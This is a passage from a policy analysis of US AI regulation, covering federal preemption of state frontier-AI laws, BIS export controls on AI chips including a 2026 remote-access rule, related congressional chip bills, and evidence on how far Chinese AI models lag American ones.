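Unless Congress assigns the decision to an agency, judges will decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one when a developer sues the state. A 1999 financial privacy law has a federal regulator make a similar decision. For the FRONTIER Act, the obvious choice would be the new Under Secretary for AI Security. That official would know more about audits than most judges, but would work for the same Commerce Department that Trump ordered to identify "onerous" state AI laws. An administration that disliked state regulation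 could turn the federal minimum into a maximum by finding that few state laws were more protective. Congress could reduce this risk by defining "more protective" in the bill and letting states appeal to a court.

### One standard for a national market

The best argument for a federal ceiling on state rules is that developers usually train one model for the whole country. If Illinois requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model, the company will probably make the change everywhere, because a separate Illinois version would cost too much. The strictest state then sets the rule for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators.

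State rules can also contradict each other. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example from online safety at a Washington panel on 1 December. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Republican Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, argued that a patchwork of fifty laws could cause the country to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

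In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption less than Wagener assumes, or AI raises productivity less, most of the saving disappears.

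The estimate is also of little use for judging section 9(b). Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and these cover far more than catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place, so it could produce only a small part of the saving. The frontier laws also apply mainly to very large companies that can afford lawyers. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for general AI laws, which affect many small firms, than for the laws that section 9(b) would displace.

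### States as a testing ground and a safeguard

State legislators answer that Congress can learn from what they try. Fiefia, who was also on the December panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy". The June draft supports his point, since it adopted many provisions of the state frontier laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the state laws are too recent for anyone to tell whether they prevent accidents. So far they are mostly evidence that legislators can define a frontier developer and pass such a law.

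States can also act when Congress does not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. A ceiling would remove that backstop and leave later changes to the same Congress. If the federal audit proved too weak in 2029, Illinois could not require a stronger one, and a new federal bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Fiefia objected even to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

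EPIC's director, Alan Butler, does not oppose a national law. Keith reports that Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with direct contradictions. If Congress did this well, states would have less reason to add rules of their own, but companies would have no guarantee against new state rules.

### Catastrophic risk for Congress, consumer harm for the states

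Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division is sensible in principle. Thieves who steal a model's weights in California can use them against people in Ohio, and federal officials have classified intelligence about such threats that state officials usually lack. States have long experience with fraud and child protection, and their mistakes in those areas do less damage in other states.

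Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division. It preserves state laws protecting minors and most state rules on how businesses use AI. The boundary is less clear when the same company trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it. If a state prohibits the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, the company may have to retrain the model to comply. The bill explicitly protects state rules for minors, but it protects rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive duties on developers in training or releasing models.

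Fiefia's bill went beyond the role he would give states, because it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027. The bill is consistent with his division of roles if states should deal with catastrophic risk only until Congress does. That could take some time, since none of the three panelists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

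The floor may make agreement harder because it would give companies new federal duties without protecting them from stricter state ones, leaving them less reason to support the bill. Two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft with its broad freeze, according to Tech Policy Press. Obernolte has not accepted the change, and Jung expects any preemption of state laws to require a compromise between the parties. As Lau and colleagues note, Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the states may move faster than Congress.

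## How US export law reaches chips and data centres abroad

States can regulate AI developers, but only the federal government controls exports. Its export rules cover many chips that have never been in the United States, which gives the government some power over foreign data centres that it could not otherwise regulate.

This power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. The act requires the President to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners handle them. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, the 2018 act has no expiry date. Anyone who wilfully violates it can go to prison for up to 20 years.

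### A Taiwanese-made chip in a Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers containing Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that people still often use as a unit of computing power. Nvidia designed the chip in California, TSMC made it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese manufacturer built the servers, which will go straight to Malaysia. The seller has to work out whether this shipment needs an American licence.

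The first question is whether a chip is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which means that the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apply to it wherever it goes. These rules cover everything in the United States, all American-made items abroad, and foreign-made goods with more than a minimum share of controlled American content, usually a quarter of their value.

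The H100 is subject to the EAR for another reason, the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers foreign-made items produced directly from specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was itself a product of such technology. BIS has written several versions for different products and buyers, and the version for advanced computing applies to AI chips going anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip remains subject to the EAR after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made server.

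Many items subject to the EAR need no licence. To find out whether a chip needs one, the seller looks it up on BIS's control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The H100 falls under entry 3A090, which covers chips above certain performance levels.

Sending the servers from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export, which means moving an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Since 19 November 2026, these chips have needed a licence to go to Malaysia, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. If the Malaysian company later passes the servers to another company in Malaysia or starts using them for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer under the EAR and can also need a licence.

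The buyer may also be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other organisations that can receive specified items only under a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year.

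End-use controls require a licence because of how the item will be used, even if the country and the buyer are acceptable. They apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of sale. The letter takes effect without a public rulemaking, and competitors may not know about it. According to press reports, BIS used such a letter in November 2024 to make TSMC stop shipping some advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

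### American tools and allied governments

TSMC can hardly make an advanced chip without American products. Chip designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence to lay out billions of transistors. Factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to coat silicon wafers, etch them and check them for defects. Almost every advanced AI chip made outside China is therefore a direct product of American technology.

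TSMC also needs spare parts, software updates and new machines. BIS could seriously damage the company by cutting off these supplies, without going to a Taiwanese court. In 2020, BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months.

BIS depends much more on other governments to control chip-making machines. The most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. ASML makes some of its light sources in San Diego, so BIS can claim authority under US law over some of its machines. But the Dutch and Japanese governments can license sales directly, and both introduced their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 BIS extended the EAR to more foreign-made items, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. BIS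 exempted chip-making tools shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. Forcing American rules on these companies might have ended their governments' cooperation or encouraged the companies to replace American parts.

BIS also needs foreign governments' help with enforcement. Its officers need the Malaysian government's permission to inspect a data centre in Malaysia, and they have no power to seize servers there. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS warned that it would consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

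### The remote access rule

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips could apparently still rent them. For example, a Malaysian company could own the chips and keep them in Malaysia while engineers in China used them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

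BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice on 15 November and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) was published on 16 November and took effect on 19 November.

The main provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the group consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

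The licence requirement also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Singaporean developer that used 1,000 H100s to run its model for a Chinese bank could therefore bring the data centre under the rule.

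Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are, including whether Chinese owners control any of them, and how the data centre checks them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. When a seller ships chips without a licence, it must also warn the recipient that later use for a restricted customer above the limit would need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

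A separate provision requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS sees too high a risk that someone in these countries will pass the chips on to a prohibited user. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. Holland & Knight say that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies.

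The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the AI chips they design. Factories already had to presume that some advanced chips were controlled unless they could show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers, who cannot get the status that designers in many allied countries can.

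The data-centre control has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products on a shopping site. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new text or images do not qualify.

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

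The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering this control. But American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia and demand its records much more easily than they could in Malaysia.

### How much computing power the rule allows

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It can perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

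National Law Review uses a figure of 15,832 for the H100. A data centre would therefore need 758 of these chips to exceed the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer models. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the limit. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so five racks exceed it.

At full speed, 758 H100s would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable assumption. That leaves about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act, the chips would have to run for

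10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 10.6 years. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, it would take about 5.3 years.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, had a more generous limit. One of its exceptions let a foreign buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26,900,000 each year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The table compares the two limits with the cluster a developer would need to finish a frontier training run in 90 days.

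| Computing power | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations (16-bit, 40% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access limit | 12,000,000 | 758 | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule exception, one year's chips | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Cluster for a 90-day frontier run | about 514,000,000 | about 32,500 | 90 days |

The Diffusion Rule's limit applied to chips delivered in a year, so a buyer could have had about 5,100 H100s after three years. The remote access rule's limit instead applies to all the computing power that restricted companies can use at one data centre, or at several that work as a unit, regardless of when the chips arrived.

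If BIS only wanted to prevent frontier training runs, it could have set the limit more than 40 times higher. A cluster just above the limit can still do useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips. A company could also use such a cluster to adapt existing models or answer questions from many users.

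BIS says the rule is about computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The limit fits this broader aim, because a company that wants to sell an AI service or use one for cyberattacks needs chips long after training ends. Data centres also lose more customers under the limit, since even a medium-sized Chinese company might rent 758 chips for ordinary business. BIS can license harmless uses, but it has to examine each application.

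A Chinese company could also get around a limit that applies to each data centre separately by renting 700 H100s, which is below the limit, in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would be inconvenient for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering users' questions. BIS has tried to limit such arrangements by counting "linked data centers" together, including those connected only by software.

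It also relies on an older control that has no TPP limit and, under BIS's reading, applies if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. The 600 chips have a combined TPP of 9.5 million, which is below the new limit, but the company uses 60% of the capacity, so the older control applies. If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to the company, the company uses only a tenth of the capacity but exceeds the new limit.

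### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere in the world. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could have received the chips under an exception, and the rule would have capped imports by many other countries. The Biden administration published it a week before leaving office. After protests from industry and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

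The repeal also removed an export control on model weights. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would have presumed approval for the 18 allies and refusal for everyone else.

A foreign direct product rule extended this control to some models trained abroad. It treated the foreign data centre as a factory and its controlled chips as a major component, so the model's weights became a product subject to the EAR. This would have given BIS authority over a model that a foreign company trained in its own country without American engineers.

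Without the control, an American developer has no general duty to get a licence before copying its most capable model to a data centre in, say, India. It has commercial reasons to protect the weights, but BIS would no longer check whether the foreign site was secure. BIS could probably still restrict a particular transfer with an "is informed" letter if it learned of the plan in time.

The new rule burdens most of the world much less. A French company can buy chips for its own use without a licence, as it could have under the Diffusion Rule's exception for allies. An Indian company no longer faces a national cap. But the US government has also given up most of its control over where the largest foreign data centres are built, unless they serve restricted companies or need a licence for another reason.

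### Is renting out a computer an export?

The EAR regulate commodities, software and technology. When a data centre rents out chips, it keeps them, and the customer may receive only the results of a calculation. BIS concluded in 2009 that such a rental was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

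BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute. The bill had not passed when BIS issued the rule, so data centres could argue that the agency claimed a power it had asked Congress for but not received.

Agencies sometimes support a bill to remove doubt about a power they believe they already have, and Congress can fail to pass one for reasons unrelated to its merits, so neither is strong evidence that the agency lacks the power. A judge would mainly look at the text of the 2018 act.

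BIS has a good legal argument for requiring a licence when a seller ships new chips. The sale is clearly an export or re-export of a commodity, and officials have long required licences based on how the buyer will use a product. A licence requirement for chips that will serve a Chinese military contractor by remote access is similar to one for machine parts that will go into a missile factory.

The argument is harder to make for chips installed years ago. BIS says that an in-country transfer occurs when the chips' owner switches from a permitted use to a prohibited one, and the EAR already define such a transfer to include a change in end use. But a data centre that replaces a Thai customer with a Chinese one may be running the same software on the same chips in the same building. Its operator could argue that the end use has not changed, because it is still renting out the chips. WilmerHale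 notes that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

BIS's position on existing contracts is also unclear. Data centres already serving restricted customers must get a licence by February or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition this licence would lift. BIS may have threatened these companies' future supplies because fining them for chips they had bought legally would be harder to defend.

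The older control, which has no TPP limit, dates from October 2023 and covers advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now says that this wording has always covered a data centre's main remote user, and it tells companies to report their own past violations. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable".

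Some of the rule's supporters describe the earlier law differently. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If remote access was a loophole, it was probably legal before the rule. A company facing a penalty over a 2024 contract could make that argument and cite BIS's earlier advice.

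After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept BIS's reading of the 2018 act, but companies might struggle to get the question to court. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for challenging an agency's actions in court. A data centre operator could still claim that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or it could wait for a penalty and contest that. Many companies would rather not sue an agency whose licences they need. The rule could therefore change how data centres operate for years before a court decides whether it is lawful, if one ever does.

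### Three chip bills in Congress

Congress could settle part of this dispute in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that on 3 December 2026 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding three chip bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and comparable chips from other companies. Under current law, the administration can decide whether to license these sales. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling the chips to China, and the act would stop him from reversing that policy during the ban. The administration could still license sales of the H200, an older and slower chip, as it has done case by case.

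The act also contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. If they clearly cover computing services, BIS would no longer need to argue that a change of customer is a transfer of hardware. But the provisions might not help BIS penalise companies for contracts made before the act.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory of them. One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a computer at a known location. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could show that a chip sold to Brazil had ended up in China, though it would not give an exact address.

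Nvidia and other companies had warned through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. A few days before Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-location software. Tracking would help against smuggling but would do little about remote access, since a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments over tighter limits on sales to China, and the administration would then have to apply US controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but the softened version would let them do so with American permission.

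Servicing matters because these machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts. It is also hard to regulate through the EAR, because a Dutch engineer who repairs a machine with Dutch parts may not be exporting anything American. The act would give the administration a clearer mandate from Congress, but the administration would still need the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, or at least not to order their companies to ignore the American rules. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands has a strong reason to resist.

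MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version. In mid-October the Senate still had only a committee version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

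As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. With Scott's approval, the three bills will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. But negotiators can still remove a measure before they release the text. In 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

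## Whether chip controls slow AI development in other countries

Supporters of the chip bills expect them to hold back AI development in China, and Washington has had this aim for years. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from a think tank in Washington, lists cutting China off from advanced AI chips among the reasons for the first broad controls of October 2022. Success depends on four steps:

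1. The controls reduce the number of advanced chips that a country's developers can use.
2. With fewer chips, the developers train less and serve fewer users.
3. Their models therefore reach a given ability later.
4. The delay is long enough to matter.

People also use "AI development" for four different outcomes:

- Capability is how good the country's best model is.
- Scale is how many people and companies can use that model, and how heavily.
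- Cost is what it takes to train and run the model.
- Chipmaking is how many AI chips the country's own industry can produce.

Chip controls can affect model quality, the scale of AI use and domestic chipmaking in different directions. A developer may train an excellent model and then lack the chips to run it for users. A shortage that limits the scale of a country's AI use can also help its chipmakers, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei.

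### China's share of the world's AI compute

The research organisation Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed by that of an H100. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and other trade data that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner rather than location and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

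Smuggling has added substantially to China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's AI compute. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000. But at Epoch's median, smuggled chips add only about three percentage points to China's share of the world's AI compute.

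ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and access to Western clouds. A second analyst there estimated that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025.

Rented compute is the least certain part of these totals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is an extreme case, but it would mean Chinese companies rented several times as much compute as they owned. Cloud providers do not publish the actual amount. BIS may get a better estimate through the remote access rule, since exporters now have to ask data centres who their customers are.

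China's small share of compute does not prove that the controls caused the shortage. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other countries affected by new controls had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying anything close to that proportion, it would own far more compute today. However, the Chinese government is responsible for some of the shortfall, because it restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, after the US allowed sales to resume in July 2025.

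### Huawei's production

Chinese chips could make up for the missing American ones if Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, produced enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and they are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million:

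880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's best chip for 2026 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Export controls on chipmaking machines explain much of the difference. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

Memory is the more immediate limit on how many chips Huawei can produce. Before BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it could make chips worth about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions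 about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

These forecasts depend on outside estimates of factory capacity, and H100-equivalents ignore memory speed. Huawei compares better on memory speed, but its output by that measure would still be only about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei can also connect thousands of weaker chips into one system, though it has not published the figures needed to judge how well this works. Even if the estimates are far off, Huawei would remain far behind. Its chip production is therefore strong evidence that controls on memory and chipmaking machines slow chipmaking in China.

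As an example of the shortage, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 in early 2028. Computing capacity in the rest of the world will probably grow faster over that period, since, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

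### Shortages at Chinese developers

The clearest evidence that a lack of chips limits Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek. When it released its V4 model in April 2026, the company said it had limited capacity to serve the larger version, V4-Pro, because it lacked high-end compute, according to Gizchina. DeepSeek had little reason to invent a shortage that could drive customers away. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek expected the shortage to last until Huawei shipped its new systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

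The controls also affect training. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's chips. It could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations that they would soon overtake American companies. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference that January that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. If that is typical, a shortage of chips reduces both scale and the number of experiments that lead to better models.

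In August 2025, a Huawei executive gave a much more confident account, claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips and stands to gain from this claim, so its customers' experience is better evidence.

The shortage has not made Chinese models expensive to use. CAISI (2026) compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro cost less on five of seven tests. Low prices are weak evidence of low costs, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. Analysts at TrendForce expect V4-Pro to become cheaper once Huawei delivers more systems, which suggests the shortage has kept its price up.

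### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between a system's ability and the task's difficulty:

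p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI converted the models' abilities into scores on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times better (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The two models were close in mathematics, but in hacking V4-Pro solved about 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

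In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro had performed as well as American models only two months older. CAISI works for the department that runs the export controls, so it might seem to have an interest in finding a large gap, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Some of the tests were also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. It put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models lagged by about four months in 2026.

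The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, "China has caught up in frontier AI". On one widely used index, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models, which were at most a few weeks old.

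Other assessments were less favorable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the newest American ones at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
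| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mowshowitz, overall | Kimi K3 | 4 months at least, probably 6 |

The lag has probably shrunk since 2025, but it is larger on long or unfamiliar tasks. These estimates compare public releases, so they miss any stronger models that companies on either side use internally but have not released.

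### Why a small gap is not proof of failure

A gap of a few months between US and Chinese AI doesn't prove that the controls failed, as critics often claim, because the gap might have been smaller without them. China has many excellent AI researchers and some very rich technology companies, so with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips it might have caught up or taken the lead. A large gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked either, since it could have other causes, such as Chinese firms' lower revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

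A constant gap in months can also mean a growing gap in capability when progress speeds up. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long (2^(8/4) = 4). When the doubling time was seven months, an eight-month lag meant handling tasks a little under half as long (2^(8/7) ≈ 2.2).

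Benchmarks measure a model's capability but are a poor guide to how many copies of it a country can run. Two countries may have equally good models while one can run ten times as many copies. The number of copies matters for work that can be split among them, such as searching a country's software for flaws or running thousands of research experiments.

The controls also take effect slowly. The models of early 2026 benefited from chips that Chinese companies had bought or stockpiled before the rules tightened. A better test will come in 2027 and 2028, after the memory stockpile has run out and American developers have trained models in their largest new data centres. If the gap is still four months then, it will be much harder to argue that compute decides who leads.

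### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If an American company develops a model that can break into hospital networks, hospitals have perhaps four to seven months to fix the flaws before anyone can download a similar model. But a hospital that takes a year to replace old software gains little from a six-month delay. Moonshot's safeguards would not have helped hospitals, since Kimi K3 assisted with exploits and attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

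A lead of a few months probably matters less than scale in military competition, because armed forces usually take years to adopt a new system. It could matter much more if AI systems start doing most of the work of building their successors, since a small lead might then grow quickly, though nobody has evidence yet on whether it would.

### Huawei's protected market

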